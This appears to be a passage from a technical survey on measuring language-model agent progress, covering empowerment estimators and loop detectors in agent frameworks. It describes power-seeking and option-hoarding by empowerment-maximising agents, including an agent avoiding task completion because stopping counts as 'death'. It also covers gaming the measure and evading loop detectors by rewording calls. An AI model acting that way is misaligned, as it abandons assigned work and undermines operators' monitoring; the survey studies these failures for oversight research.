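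### Options held and results achieved

Salge and colleagues write that empowerment measures how the agent could affect the world, whether or not it does so. Its value depends on the agent's state, not on how the agent got there. Jung and colleagues compare a state of high empowerment to the position of a goalkeeper who waits in the middle of the goal before a penalty. The keeper can go either way from there, but has to give up one of those options to save the shot.

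In another example from Jung and colleagues, which closely resembles the parcel example, a taxi in a five-by-five grid has to collect a passenger from one of four places and deliver them to another. Three-step empowerment rises when the taxi is at or near the waiting passenger, and after the pick-up it rises at or near the destination. These locations are the subgoals of the task, and computing empowerment identifies them without a description of the task. But the increase comes from being able to pick up or deliver the passenger, so a taxi that stayed beside the passenger without ever picking them up would keep its high score.

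Empowerment works best when success means staying in a position that keeps many options open. Jung and colleagues chose control problems of this kind, such as balancing a pole, where the desired state also gives the controller the most influence. Salge and colleagues warn that an agent maximising empowerment will not seek a desired state that offers few options. Run A's destination is such a state because it is a cell against a wall.

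### Estimating it for language-model agents

A language-model agent can write any text as an action, and the same state may be worded in many ways, so counting outcomes is impractical. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) replaces the counts with EELMA, a neural estimator that learns from recorded runs.

1. A text encoder turns each observation and action into a list of numbers.
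2. For each step, the software picks a later observation from the same run, with nearer ones more likely.
3. Two scoring functions learn to recognise this true later observation among observations from other runs. One receives only the current observation o, and the other also receives the action a.
4. The estimate is the average difference between the two scores for the true later observation o*: f(o, a, o*) − f(o, o*).

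If the action does not help to identify what came later, the difference is close to zero.

Song and colleagues call the result effective empowerment. It is the mutual information under the agent's own choices, whereas channel capacity uses the choices that would maximize it. Effective empowerment reflects the influence an agent exerts more than the options it has, so it avoids part of the problem with the parcel. But an agent that always takes the same action in a given state has an effective empowerment of zero, even if that action is always right, because its choice carries no information.

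Suppose an agent produces runs A and C equally often, because half its orders are for each end of the corridor. Its action is predictable everywhere except in cell 5 with the parcel, where turning left or right gives 1 bit of information about the next state. The average over ten steps is 0.1 bits. If all its orders were for one end, the same competent agent would score 0. The estimate therefore describes an agent over many runs with varied goals, and is of little use for judging any single run.

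There is some theoretical reason to expect a link between effective empowerment and ability. Song and colleagues adapt a theorem in which effective empowerment sets a lower limit on the agent's average reward across all possible goals. The theorem assumes that rewards are spread evenly over all states, that the agent can reach every state, and that it favours actions leading to reward. Because the limit applies to an average, it gives no guarantee for the one goal that an operator cares about.

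The researchers first tested the estimator in two text games, a small grid with boxes and the Tower of Hanoi (a puzzle about moving disks between rods), where they could calculate empowerment directly. Across the games' states, the estimates had a rank correlation of between 0.80 and 0.94 with the directly calculated values, where 1 means identical order. An agent shut in by fixed boxes had very low empowerment, and one that could push the boxes had the highest.

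When another model reworded the observations in the grid, direct counting was off by 0.30 bits and EELMA by 0.05 bits. The paper's results for the reworded Tower of Hanoi are hard to reconcile. One table lists an error of 0.13 bits for EELMA, but an appendix lists an average estimate of 0.03 bits where the true value is 0.30.

Changes that made agents better at the games generally raised their empowerment too. When Song and colleagues removed the instruction to reason before acting, empowerment fell from 0.19 to 0.01 bits in the grid and from 0.29 to 0.09 bits in the Tower of Hanoi.

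### Correlation with task scores

The more realistic test was WebArena, a set of copied websites on which agents carry out errands such as finding the price range of a printer. Song and colleagues compared four models from 2024 and 2025 on four sites, scoring them by discounted reward, which gives less credit to slower successes. On three sites, the rank correlation between empowerment and this reward was 0.83 to 0.94, although each correlation was computed from only four models. There was no relationship on the shopping site. When they pooled all 16 combinations of model and site, the correlation was 0.39, compared with 0.16 for the best simple alternative, the entropy of state visits.

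How closely empowerment matches performance depends on how performance is scored. On three of the four sites, the OpenAI model with the highest success rate of the three was not the most empowered. On the copy of Reddit, o3 completed 17% of its tasks with an estimated empowerment of 0.39 bits, while GPT-4o completed 14% with 0.71 bits. o3 took more steps to succeed, which lowered its discounted reward, so empowerment partly tracked speed here.

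Some of the influence that empowerment measured was unrelated to the tasks. Qwen2.5-32B did poorly on the Reddit copy but had about as much empowerment as o3. In 41% of its runs, it left the copied site for the open web, usually for the real Reddit. It had plenty of control over which pages it saw there, but it could not complete the task on any of them. Empowerment, like coverage, does not detect this kind of wandering.

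τ-bench simulates customer service, with agents making structured requests to company software. Across three sizes of one model, empowerment on airline tasks rose with size, from 0.59 to 0.71 to 0.74 bits, and so did the reward. On retail tasks, where the models passed only 3% to 7% of the time, empowerment fell as size increased. The smaller models invented many different invalid requests and received many different error messages, so their actions did determine what they observed.

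The same weakness makes empowerment as easy to game as novelty. If an agent can print any one of 1,024 words to its own terminal, it has 10 bits of control over its next observation, even if it does no work on its task. Limiting the representation to the files or accounts that matter would prevent this, but choosing which ones matter again requires knowledge of the task.

EELMA takes fairly little computation. Training took about four hours on one graphics processor, and for WebArena, EELMA added about 5% to the resources needed to collect the runs. Its estimates became stable with about half the data. A language model asked to estimate empowerment directly from a definition and a summary of the transitions gave answers 10 to 25 times too high in the text games.

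### A login as a jump in control

Song and colleagues also used the estimator to find single actions that matter. They changed the shopping site's administration pages so that the agent had to find a username and password on another page and log in. GPT-4o with a memory of one step succeeded in 137 of 182 runs. Typing valid login details scored an average of 0.27 bits, compared with −0.09 bits for invalid ones. True mutual information cannot be negative, so the negative value comes from approximation error.

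Most of the reliable difference came from the password. The gap for usernames was not statistically significant, partly because few were invalid, and a correct username is useless without the right password. The estimator learned that an agent can affect much more of the site after a valid login, even though nobody had specified that logging in was important.

A jump of this kind gives an operator good reason to look at what the agent is doing. It would be a poor measure of progress, because the score would also rise if the agent logged in to an account it should not use.

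### As a drive to explore

In training, empowerment has mostly served as an extra reward in tasks that rarely provide rewards of their own. Salge and colleagues do not consider it an exploration method, because an agent that already has many options can stay where it is. An agent may still explore as a by-product of learning how its actions work.

Massari, Biehl and colleagues (2021), in *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments*, tested this in three small grid worlds that give a reward only when the agent completes the task. Their software trains two predictors of the next observation, and only one of them receives the agent's action. The reward is the first predictor's loss minus the second's, so the agent earns more where knowing its action improves the prediction:

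r = loss without the action − loss with the action.

Like EELMA, this measures influence under the agent's current behaviour instead of capacity. The researchers compared an agent rewarded for this influence with one that had no extra reward and with a curious agent, which was rewarded for observations that a network reconstructed poorly after compressing them. The table gives the number of training steps before an agent first succeeded in eight consecutive episodes, averaged over ten training runs. A run that never reached that point counted as 10 million steps.

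| Grid world | No extra reward | Curiosity | Empowerment-inspired reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three rooms with unlocked doors | 6.7 million | 0.33 million | 0.67 million |
| One locked door and a key | 2.8 million | 1.2 million | 2.7 million |
| A key behind one door, a ball behind another | 0.25 million | 0.28 million | 0.21 million |

The empowerment-inspired reward helped a great deal in the first world, though curiosity worked twice as fast. It made no real difference in the second. It was the fastest in the third, but its advantage over no extra reward was small and only just statistically significant. Massari and colleagues call the results preliminary. The results support empowerment as one exploration bonus among several, in worlds where opening doors and picking up keys is itself the task.

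### Hoarding options and gaining power

An agent that tries to maximise its empowerment has a reason to keep its options open even when the task requires using them. In the corridor with a two-step horizon, such an agent would do best to walk to cell 4, one step short of the parcel, and stay there, keeping the option of picking the parcel up without ever using it.

Many useful steps are irreversible in this way, such as sending a message, submitting a form or deleting old files. The last step of a task often reduces empowerment the most. In WebArena, an agent ends its task with a stop command, and its empowerment is then zero because nothing it does has any effect. Salge and colleagues treat zero empowerment as equivalent to the agent's death and describe avoiding it as a natural drive. This drive makes sense for an organism, but it would give a software agent a reason not to finish its task.

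One agent's control can also limit another's. In *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026) simulated two pendulums whose tips were joined by an elastic cord. Each had a motor and acted to maximise its control over its own angle. When one motor was much stronger, that pendulum tended to swing upright and hold the weaker one down through the cord, though neither had been instructed to dominate. When the motors were similar in strength, both pendulums could stand upright, but each usually had less empowerment than a pendulum that dominated the other.

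Agents may seek power even when they aren't rewarded for empowerment. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) cites a 2021 proof by Turner and colleagues that optimal behaviour tends to involve seeking power across a wide range of goals, because power is useful for most of them. An agent with an ordinary goal can at least use its power to pursue that goal. If empowerment is itself the reward, the agent has no reason to stop accumulating it, and would value passwords and access rights whether or not a task needed them. Song and colleagues acknowledge that optimising for empowerment can encourage gaming and unsafe exploration, and recommend combining the measure with task scores and explicit safety checks.

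### Empowering people instead

One response to these dangers is to have the machine maximise a person's empowerment instead of its own. An assistant could then help without knowing what the person wants, by keeping as many options as possible open to them. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues review several such proposals. In 2017 Salge and Polani suggested a substitute for Asimov's laws of robotics that includes keeping human empowerment high. In 2020 Du and colleagues added human empowerment to an assistant's reward, approximating it by the variety of reachable final states. In 2024 Myers and colleagues trained assistants to increase how much a person's actions influence the future, without trying to infer the person's goals.

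When Shah and colleagues had one of the linked pendulums maximise the other's empowerment, the other could stand upright even with motors too weak to lift it alone. But helping one agent may reduce the freedom of others. In a simulated flock of 100 agents, all but one maximised the empowerment of a single leader. The leader's empowerment rose and it moved against the rest of the flock, while the others gave up their freedom of direction and aligned with each other. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also cite a 2026 preprint in which an assistant that maximised one person's empowerment measurably reduced a bystander's in 27% to 56% of randomly generated environments.

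The November 2026 paper by Ruiz-Serra and colleagues asks whether a person with high empowerment can actually attain their goals. It considers a person who has one of N possible goals and interacts with a machine that does not know which. The paper proves a chain of inequalities:

B ≤ I(G; ξ) ≤ I(A → ξ) ≤ E.

B rises with the person's chances of attaining each goal if they pursued it. I(G; ξ), which the paper calls goal revelation, is how much an observer can learn about the goal G from the resulting sequence of states ξ. I(A → ξ) is the information that the person's actions actually carry into that sequence, and E is the person's empowerment. A person who can reliably attain any of their goals must have high empowerment, but the paper gives two simple counterexamples to the converse.

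In one example, a person has four possible goals and three steps to act. The first machine blocks all four goals but gives the person a board of seven switches that do nothing else. At each step the person can flip one switch or none, which makes 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 sequences, or 9 bits of empowerment. The second machine lets the person attain any goal at any of the three steps. That makes twelve successful sequences and one in which nothing happens, or 3.70 bits. An assistant that maximised human empowerment would choose the first machine, even though it blocks every goal.

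The second counterexample concerns goal revelation. Suppose a person pursues one of two goals, and 90% of the time an interface delivers the one they pursue. An observer learns 0.9 bits about the goal. If someone rewires the interface so that pursuing either goal delivers the other, the observer still learns 0.9 bits, although the person now never gets what they want.

The measures agree better in environments without such traps. The researchers generated 1,000 random environments with 50 states each, in which every outcome was a possible goal and there were no useless switches or swapped wires. Under these favourable conditions, the state with the highest empowerment also had the highest goal revelation in 58% of the environments.

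Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also provide a version that an operator could estimate from the logs of a deployed system. If P is the share of interactions in which people attain the goal they pursued, and Q is the share expected by chance, goal revelation is at least

P log₂(P/Q) + (1 − P) log₂((1 − P)/(1 − Q)).

With four goals, a success rate of 90% and a chance rate of 25%, the measure is 1.37 bits out of a possible 2. The operator has to know which goal each person pursued and whether they reached it, so the measure is no longer a general progress signal. The researchers also advise against using it as a reward, because a system trained to raise its own measurement would corrupt that measurement.

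A list of possible goals would help a progress monitor too, even if nobody knew which goal was the right one. Suppose the parcel belongs at one end of the corridor or the other, and the agent has ten steps in all. In run D, neither delivery is possible after the first step, because the agent would still need ten steps and has only nine. In run B, both become impossible after the second step. A monitor that counted the goals still within reach could raise an alarm when the count hit zero, much earlier than most signals based on repetition. In runs A and C, both deliveries remain possible until step 5, and one remains possible after that. The count can also fall when the agent is making progress. In A, it drops from two to one when the agent turns back towards cell 0, as the task requires.

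## Rules that detect loops in language-model agents

A loop detector reads the log of a language-model agent's tool calls and raises an alarm when the agent repeats itself. Unlike empowerment, it needs no model of the agent's environment, only the log and a definition of what counts as a repeat. The underlying assumption is that an agent that repeats a call and gets the same result has neither learned nor changed anything. Several agents on the market run such a detector by default.

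The usual reason for adding a loop-detection rule is cost. In *Gemini 2.5 Pro*, a post on Google's developer forum, a user described an agent that called a tool successfully and then kept going, in some cases for 37 hours. The user's application made 83 requests to the model in one day, which cost more than £400.

### From a log to an alarm

Most detectors follow some version of this procedure.

1. Normalise the tool call: put its inputs in a standard order and drop details that change every time, such as identifiers.
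2. Pair the call with its result, normalised in the same way. Some detectors skip this step and use only the call.
3. Compare the new pair with the pairs in a window of recent steps.
4. Count the matches.
5. If the count reaches a threshold, respond. The software may record the event, warn the agent, hand the next turn to a stronger model, refuse to run the call or end the run.

If x_t is the normalised pair at step t and the window covers the last w steps, the count is

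c_t = number of steps i in the window for which x_i = x_t,

including step t itself, and the alarm sounds when c_t reaches a threshold k.

In the parcel corridor, the call is the move and the result is the cell where the agent lands. With w = 10 and k = 3, the rule flags D at step 3 and B at step 5, when the agent moves right to cell 1 for the third time. It never flags A or C, because each contains ten different call-result pairs. A's return trip repeats no pairs, since moving right to cell 3 and moving left to cell 3 are different pairs even if the result shows only the cell. C also fails, but the rule can't catch it at any threshold because none of its pairs repeat.

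### OpenHands' five patterns

OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, checks the history since the user's last message for five patterns.

| Pattern | Documented threshold |
|---|---|
| The same action with the same result | 4 times |
| The same action with an error each time | 3 times |
| Consecutive messages from the agent, with no user input | 3 messages |
| Two action-result pairs in alternation | 6 cycles |
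| Errors because the conversation is too long for the model to take in | None given |

The lower threshold for errors makes sense because an error is better evidence that the action isn't working. In an older version of the OpenHands code, the three errors don't have to match. That version treats messages as a loop only if the agent sends the same one three times with no tool result in between.

The documentation and the older code may differ on alternation. The code checks the last six action-result pairs and flags a run if the first, third and fifth match and the second, fourth and sixth match. This is three trips back and forth, so the rule flags run B at step 6. If a "cycle" in the documentation means one action-result pair, the two sources are consistent. If it means a full trip back and forth, six cycles take twelve steps, and the rule would never flag a ten-step run like B. OpenHands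 lets developers change this threshold and those for the first three patterns, so it helps to test how the alternation threshold counts cycles before relying on it.

The definition of "the same" matters as much as the thresholds. According to the documentation, two actions match only if the tool, the content and the agent's accompanying thought all match. An agent that runs one command four times but words its reason differently each time therefore doesn't count as repeating itself. The older code compared the results of shell commands more loosely, checking the command and its exit code (a number that indicates success or failure) but not the output. Four checks on a long computation could therefore look identical even though the output showed progress. The current documentation lists the content of the result among the things compared.

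These rules miss longer cycles. Suppose an agent reads a file, makes an edit that the editor rejects, runs the tests and starts again, getting the same three results every time. No action occurs twice in a row, and the alternation rule detects only cycles of two actions. The general count with k = 3 would detect the loop at step 7, when the agent reads the file for the third time.

### Detectors that ignore the result

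Many detectors compare only the calls. OpenClaw's *Tool-loop detection* describes such a rule in an open-source assistant. On the third identical call in a row, the software adds a note to the result telling the model to change its approach. On the twentieth, it ends the turn. Any different call resets the count.

OpenClaw's earlier, more elaborate detector kept the last 30 calls, warned at 10 repeats, and blocked a call at 20 if the results were identical as well. It also looked for alternation between calls and had a separate rule for tools that check on a running job. It was off by default, and the documentation recommended it mainly for smaller models. The new rule is on by default and easier to predict, but it cannot detect an agent that alternates between two calls.

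Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent, also has loop detection on by default (Google, *Gemini CLI configuration*). Its detection code (Google, 2025) monitors repeated tool calls and repeated sentences, and has a language model check the conversation at intervals. According to a comment in koda_core's *loop_guard.rs*, part of another agent modelled on Gemini CLI, Gemini CLI looks for consecutive calls with the same name and inputs. It tells the model to take a step back the first time it finds them and stops the run the second time. According to the same comment, Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents from Anthropic and OpenAI, have no loop detection.

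The comparison includes two more detectors. *loop_detection.go*, from the coding agent Crush, combines each step's tool calls and results into a short code and raises an alarm if the same code appears more than five times in the last ten steps. Vstorm's *Stuck Loop Detection*, for a toolkit for building agents, raises an alarm after three identical calls in a row or after two calls alternate in the order A, B, A, B. The table gives the first alarm in each run of the corridor.

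| Detector | Compares | A (success) | B (loop) | C (wandering) | D (stall) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands, older code | Call and result | None | Step 6 | None | Step 4 |
| *loop_detection.go* | Call and result | None | None | None | Step 10 |
| OpenClaw | Call only | Step 3 | None | Step 3 | Step 3 |
| Vstorm | Call only | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 3 | Step 3 |

The rules that ignore results warn the successful agent at step 3 because it has moved right three times. They also warn the agent in C at step 3, when it is still doing what the task requires. Software agents have many tools where the same call does something new each time. For example, an agent that presses "next page" ten times has read ten different pages.

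Crush's rule misses B because an agent that alternates strictly between two pairs produces each pair exactly five times in any ten steps, and the rule requires more than five. Such an agent could continue forever without triggering an alarm. Lowering the limit by one would catch it.

Comparing results can also miss a real stall when the output contains a changing time or process number, as novelty monitors can. The earlier OpenClaw design therefore ignored the duration, process number, session and working directory when it compared command outcomes.

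### Counting streaks and defining "the same"

OpenRouter, which gives developers access to models from many providers, has an optional loop detector in its agent software. According to OpenRouter's *Doom-Loop Detection*, the detector keeps a streak for each tool, which grows by one each time the model repeats a call with the same inputs. The model must have seen the previous result first, so identical calls sent in one turn count as one. Using another tool in between does not reset the streak, but changing the inputs does. Repeating the same malformed call also adds to the streak.

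What these rules flag depends on how the developer defined the tools. If the agent in the parcel corridor has one tool, "move", with the direction as its input, the input changes at every step of run B, so the streak never grows. If "left" and "right" are separate tools, both streaks grow and the detector flags the run, although the agent behaves the same way. In run A the streak grows under either definition. The recommended settings block a call at a streak of 3, so the agent could not walk straight to the parcel.

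Developers can correct this with the `loopKey` setting, which defines for each tool what counts as the same call. In OpenRouter's examples, a web search can ignore capital letters and surrounding spaces, so that "Cats" and " cats " match; a shell command can count as the same only if it also runs in the same folder; and a tool that checks the status of a job can be exempt from counting. The key depends on the call's inputs and cannot include the agent's position. A developer who exempted "move" for the corridor would therefore lose the alarm for D as well.

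A developer can write a key without knowing the current task, but must know what each tool is for. The developer therefore supplies part of the representation, as Ecoffet and colleagues did when they included the game's keys in Go-Explore's description of Montezuma's Revenge.

### Repeated text and unchanged screens

An agent can also get stuck without calling any tools. OpenRouter's detector checks for a phrase repeated exactly at the end of a response and for a response identical to the previous one.

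An agent can also vary its calls but keep getting the same result. In the corridor, an agent that alternately pushed against the wall and stayed put would produce two different pairs, but the result would be cell 0 every time. On a real computer, an agent might click on ten different places in a frozen window. A rule for this case compares only the results and ignores the actions. AutoControl's *Stuck-Loop Guard (Agent Loop Progress Detection)* includes a rule that checks whether a digest of the screen ever changes, along with rules for repeated and alternating calls. zeptoclaw, an agent that operates apps, sets its limit at three unchanged screens in a row.

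A limit of three is low because a slow page may take longer than that to load, and copying text to the clipboard changes the state without changing the screen. zeptoclaw also tries to detect a simple kind of wandering by checking whether at least four of the last five actions were "back", "home" or "recent apps". This rule works only because its developers knew what these buttons do, so it would not transfer to a shell or a database.

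### Warn, block, hand over or stop

A detector that is often wrong can still be useful if its response is mild. OpenRouter offers five responses of increasing strength, and the developer chooses the streak length that triggers each one.

- Observe: the software records the repetition and does nothing else. The recommended settings start this at a streak of 2.
- Steer: the model receives a message that it is repeating itself.
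- Escalate: a stronger model takes the next turn, or the original model has to consult an adviser. The original model then continues.
- Block: the software refuses to run the call and returns an error explaining why. This starts at 3.
- Stop: the run ends, at 6.

Steering and escalation are off unless the developer turns them on. Escalation makes sense when the cheaper model can't find another approach, since a warning would not help it. But escalation costs more, so the developer can cap the number of escalations in a conversation, and OpenRouter's example allows two.

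A model can keep requesting a blocked call after receiving the error, and each request costs money even though the tool never runs. OpenRouter therefore warns developers who enable blocking without a stop. Blocking can't prevent repeated text or web searches on OpenRouter's own servers, because the detector finds them only after they have happened.

OpenHands stops the conversation and gives it the final status "stuck". OpenClaw first adds a warning note and ends the turn only after 17 more identical calls. A mistaken warning is therefore unlikely to ruin a run, but a real loop can waste 20 calls before it ends.

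When a conversation grows too long, OpenClaw replaces the older part with a summary, and the agent may then repeat something it no longer has a record of trying. OpenClaw's earlier design had an extra guard against this, which checked the first three calls after the summary and ended the run if all three were the same call with the same result.

### Waiting looks like a stall

The most common source of false alarms is probably polling, in which an agent repeatedly checks whether a job has finished. If a test suite takes ten minutes and the agent checks every minute, it may make ten identical calls and receive "still running" nine times. Even a detector that compares results can't distinguish this from a stall, because both the calls and the results repeat.

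Both OpenRouter and OpenClaw therefore let developers exempt tools. OpenClaw's own exemptions include waiting, taking a screenshot, and listing or reading the output of background processes. Exempting a tool prevents false alarms but also suppresses real ones, so an agent can wait indefinitely for a job that has crashed and will never report a result. The earlier OpenClaw rule for polling tools did not exempt them completely. It raised an alarm only when nothing had changed over many checks, but someone still had to decide how long a job may reasonably take.

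Users of the code editor Cursor have reported false alarms from its loop detection. In the forum thread *How to disable loop detection?*, a user asked the agent to play one of the ARC-AGI-3 games, and Cursor ended the run with an error about looping. A game can require the same key several times in a row. A reply in another thread, *Connectivity issues abruptly break running streams of changes*, acknowledged that loop detection could trigger incorrectly during long tasks with many changes. Neither thread shows how often this happens, and the documentation for OpenRouter and OpenClaw gives thresholds but no measured rate of false alarms.

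### New inputs and new words

According to OpenRouter, its detector misses loops in which the model adds a new timestamp or random number to each call, or rewords the same idea each time, because the repetitions don't match. A developer can fix the timestamp problem by leaving that field out of the key, but only after noticing that it changes.

Normalising more aggressively creates the opposite error. A rule that ignored all numbers would recognise a repeated search with a new timestamp, but it would also treat pages 2, 3 and 4 of the results as the same page. Fuzzy text matching can miss repetition that is worded differently. DeepEval's *Agent Loop Detection*, a measure for scoring agents' runs, compares consecutive outputs by their shared word pairs and matching stretches of characters, and treats a similarity of 0.85 as a sign of repetition. According to its documentation, this would miss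 "Search for Paris weather" followed by "Look up the forecast in Paris".

These weaknesses also make the rules easy to evade, even unintentionally. If three identical searches trigger a warning to try something different, the agent can reset the count just by adding a word to the fourth search.

Most of these rules don't detect wandering if the agent's calls and their results keep changing. For example, Zhao and colleagues observed a coding agent writing a website in the wrong folder. It would have made a different call for each new page and received a different result.

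### Step limits and loops in the program

Many systems also have a step limit, which ends a run after a fixed number of steps whatever the agent is doing. OpenHands' *On Conversation Update* gives a default of 500. Gemini CLI can similarly limit the turns in a session, but they are unlimited by default. A step limit doesn't measure progress, because it treats all runs of the same length alike. According to AutoControl's documentation, it can't distinguish a productive loop from a stuck one. It does stop wandering, which loop detectors often miss, even if the agent never repeats a call exactly.

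A limit helps only if it applies to the part of the program that repeats. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents IAL-Scan, a tool that searches agents' source code for "infinite agentic loops", which are paths through a program that can keep triggering model calls, tool calls or other agents without a reliable stopping condition. IAL-Scan examines the code before the agent runs, so it uses no trajectory and cannot judge whether a particular run is making progress.

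1. The tool translates the Python code and the settings of the agent framework (a library for building agents) into a common description of model calls, tool calls, loops, stored messages and limits.
2. It builds a graph of which parts can lead to which others and finds the cycles. Many cycles involve no visible loop in the code, because the framework passes control from one part to another.
3. It keeps the cycles that can repeatedly make costly calls or add to a growing store of messages, and discards those that an effective limit covers. A condition such as "continue while the model requests tools" doesn't count as a limit, because the model may never stop requesting them.
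4. A language model removes candidates that the code shows to be harmless. People check the rest.

The researchers applied it to 6,549 projects built with eight frameworks. The first three steps produced 340 candidates, and the language model reduced them to 74. The researchers then read the code and confirmed 68 of the 74 (91.9%), in 47 projects. The most common patterns were unlimited retries after an error (17 cases), unlimited rounds of tool calls (16), and conversations between agents with no limit on turns (14). The remaining six candidates were false alarms, where a limit existed but was hard to find in the code.

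One confirmed case was in a virtual assistant published by NVIDIA. If the model returned neither a tool call nor usable text, the program added a request for real output to the conversation and called the model again, with no limit on the number of attempts. If the model kept returning neither, the loop would continue and the conversation would grow with every round.

Fewer than 1% of the projects contained a confirmed case, but that figure is a lower bound. The researchers checked for missed cases by having a coding agent and a language model on its own search for the same fault, which turned up seven more. They searched only the 264 projects where IAL-Scan had already found a candidate and did not check the other 6,285 for misses. The language model's filtering also varied, with three runs on the same 340 candidates keeping 68, 64 and 60 of the confirmed cases.

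The coding agent found 50 of the 68 confirmed cases and the plain language model found 23, both with many more false alarms than IAL-Scan. The comparison favours IAL-Scan because the 68 cases are all ones it found, so it could not have missed any.

A program without this fault can still run an agent that loops. If the limit is 500 steps, the agent can repeat one call 500 times, and IAL-Scan would correctly report no fault. Hou, Wang and colleagues exclude cases where an agent merely fails to make progress and the code gives no sign of it. Those cases need detectors that monitor the agent as it runs.

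### Repetition in evaluations

Evaluators use repetition rules to score finished runs and to decide when a run should end. DeepEval's measure does the first. It combines three scores, each of which is 1 for no problem, 0.5 for a mild one or 0 for a severe one:

score = 0.40 × repeated calls + 0.35 × repeated text + 0.25 × recursion.

Recursion here means that part of the agent has called itself with the same input. Three identical calls anywhere in the run count as a mild problem and six as a severe one, regardless of their results or order.

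The corridor runs involve no text or recursion. A and B each contain five moves right and five moves left, so both count as mild repetition and score 0.80, though one succeeds and the other is a loop. C and D each contain ten identical moves and score 0.60. All four runs pass because the default pass mark is 0.5. An agent could make the same call a thousand times and still pass, since severe repetition of calls lowers the score by only 0.40. For repeated calls alone to cause a failure, an evaluator has to raise the pass mark or turn off at least one of the other two checks, which gives the remaining ones more weight.

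McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, used repetition to decide when to end a run. To measure how much models' performance improves with far more computation than usual, they allowed each run between 5 and 30 million tokens and up to 999 submitted answers. A model could use most of its tokens resubmitting the same answer, so a separate language model compared the submissions, and the run ended when it judged three or more in a row to be equivalent in meaning.

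This guard can detect reworded repeats of an answer, which exact matching misses. It is also nearly task-independent, because the second model only checks whether the submissions are equivalent, not whether any of them is correct.

Three equivalent answers can mean different things depending on the feedback. In one version of the experiment, the model was told whether each answer was correct, and the run ended at the first fully correct one. On tasks marked right or wrong, the guard could therefore end a run only when the model had repeated an answer already marked wrong. In the other version, the model was told only that its answer had been saved, so three equivalent answers might mean that it was stuck or that it had already solved the problem. Ending the run does no harm if the answer is right, but if it is wrong, the model loses the chance to find a better one, so the guard could slightly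 lower the measured benefit of a large budget.

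## What repetition predicts, and what happens when agents are trained to avoid it

A loop detector is useful only if runs with repetition turn out worse than runs without it. *DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they do for language-model agents and then trained agents to stop repeating themselves, so its results can be used to check whether less repetition means more progress.

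### How often looping runs fail

Chen and colleagues count a step as a looping action if its call and result both match those of an earlier step in the run. A run with at least one looping action is a looping run, and the loop rate is the share of runs that loop. This rule is much stricter than most deployed detectors. In the parcel corridor, with the cell as the result, run B has eight looping actions, starting at step 3, and run D has nine, starting at step 2. Runs A and C have none.

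The main tests used CodeGym, a benchmark that turns programming problems into tasks an agent solves through tool calls. In one task the agent counts clusters of online servers on a grid. One tool finds the next unvisited server, and another marks a server as visited. In one run the agent searched three times without marking the server it had found, so it got the same coordinates every time.

Looping runs failed more often in all six models the researchers compared. In these runs, the software summarised the older part of the history whenever the history grew too long.

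| Model | Runs | Failure rate with a loop | Failure rate without a loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1,500 | 84.9% | 67.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 400 | 70.8% | 47.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 300 | 61.1% | 36.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 300 | 51.3% | 23.9% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 300 | 41.4% | 12.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 300 | 47.6% | 11.7% |

A loop is more informative in a model that usually succeeds. Qwen3-8B fails in about two thirds of its runs even when it doesn't loop, so a loop changes its chance of failure only a little. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the percentages correspond to 49 failures in 103 looping runs and 23 in the other 197. An alarm at the first repeat would have caught about two thirds of Gemini's failures, but more than half of the alarms would have been in runs that succeeded.

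### Loops and failure may share a cause

These figures don't show that the loops caused the failures, because a hard task can cause both. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied models that reason at length and sometimes repeat the same text endlessly. One small model looped on 51% of its attempts at hard competition math problems and 13% of its attempts at easy ones.

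Length is another possible explanation. Qwen3-8B's looping runs on CodeGym were 10.5 actions longer on average than its other runs, and a longer run has more opportunities to repeat a call. An agent that has gone wrong for some other reason may also run for longer and start looping only afterwards.

One of Chen and colleagues' own comparisons supports this doubt. When Qwen3-8B had its full history, the odds of failure were 1.62 times as high in runs with a loop as in runs without one. But they were 2.00 times as high in runs where the agent repeated a call and got a new result. If wasted calls were the main reason for failure, repeated calls that returned something new should have been less strongly linked to it. Near-duplicate calls, such as calls to the same tool with slightly different inputs, were more common in runs that succeeded.

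Repetition can also be common in both successful and failed runs. In *Think Locally, Explain Globally*, Jha, Arora and colleagues (2026) examined agents that diagnose faults in computer systems. With Gemini 3 Flash, repeated steps appeared in 59% to 71% of runs in both groups. Mistakes the agent made when checking its own work separated the groups far better, appearing in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones. Jha and colleagues suggest that some repetition may be a normal part of exploring, but they report that most repeated calls retried a call that had failed, and they found no case where fetching the same data again led to a useful new analysis.

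The categories in that comparison come from *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025), which studied 1,642 runs by systems in which several language-model agents work together. Step repetition was the most common of the 14 kinds of failure, at 15.7%. The 14 percentages add up to 100%, so this is a share of all recorded failures, not of runs, and it isn't comparable with the loop rate at Meta. The category covers only unnecessary repetition, so the language model that assigned the labels had to judge what the task required.

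*Probing an Embodied LLM* (2026) comes closer to testing cause and effect, using a physical puzzle. It defines a loop as any sequence of at least three actions that occurs twice in one trial. Loops and success had a correlation of −0.69. When the researchers made the agent's observations noisier, it looped less and could solve the puzzle more often. Because they controlled the noise, the difficulty of the task can't explain the change, but the noise may have helped in ways unrelated to looping.

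### Why agents repeat themselves

One cause of repetition is that a summary of a long history may leave out what the agent has already tried. On CodeGym, Qwen3-8B looped in 29.0% of runs with its full history, 57.3% when the software summarised any history longer than 4,096 tokens, and 64.7% when the limit was 2,048. Success also fell, from 31.7% with the full history to 25.1% with the 4,096-token limit.

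To test the effect of memory directly, Chen and colleagues took 300 histories and made two versions of each, one with the agent's latest call and its result and one without. The agent repeated that call 3.3% of the time when the history included it and 48.8% of the time when it didn't.

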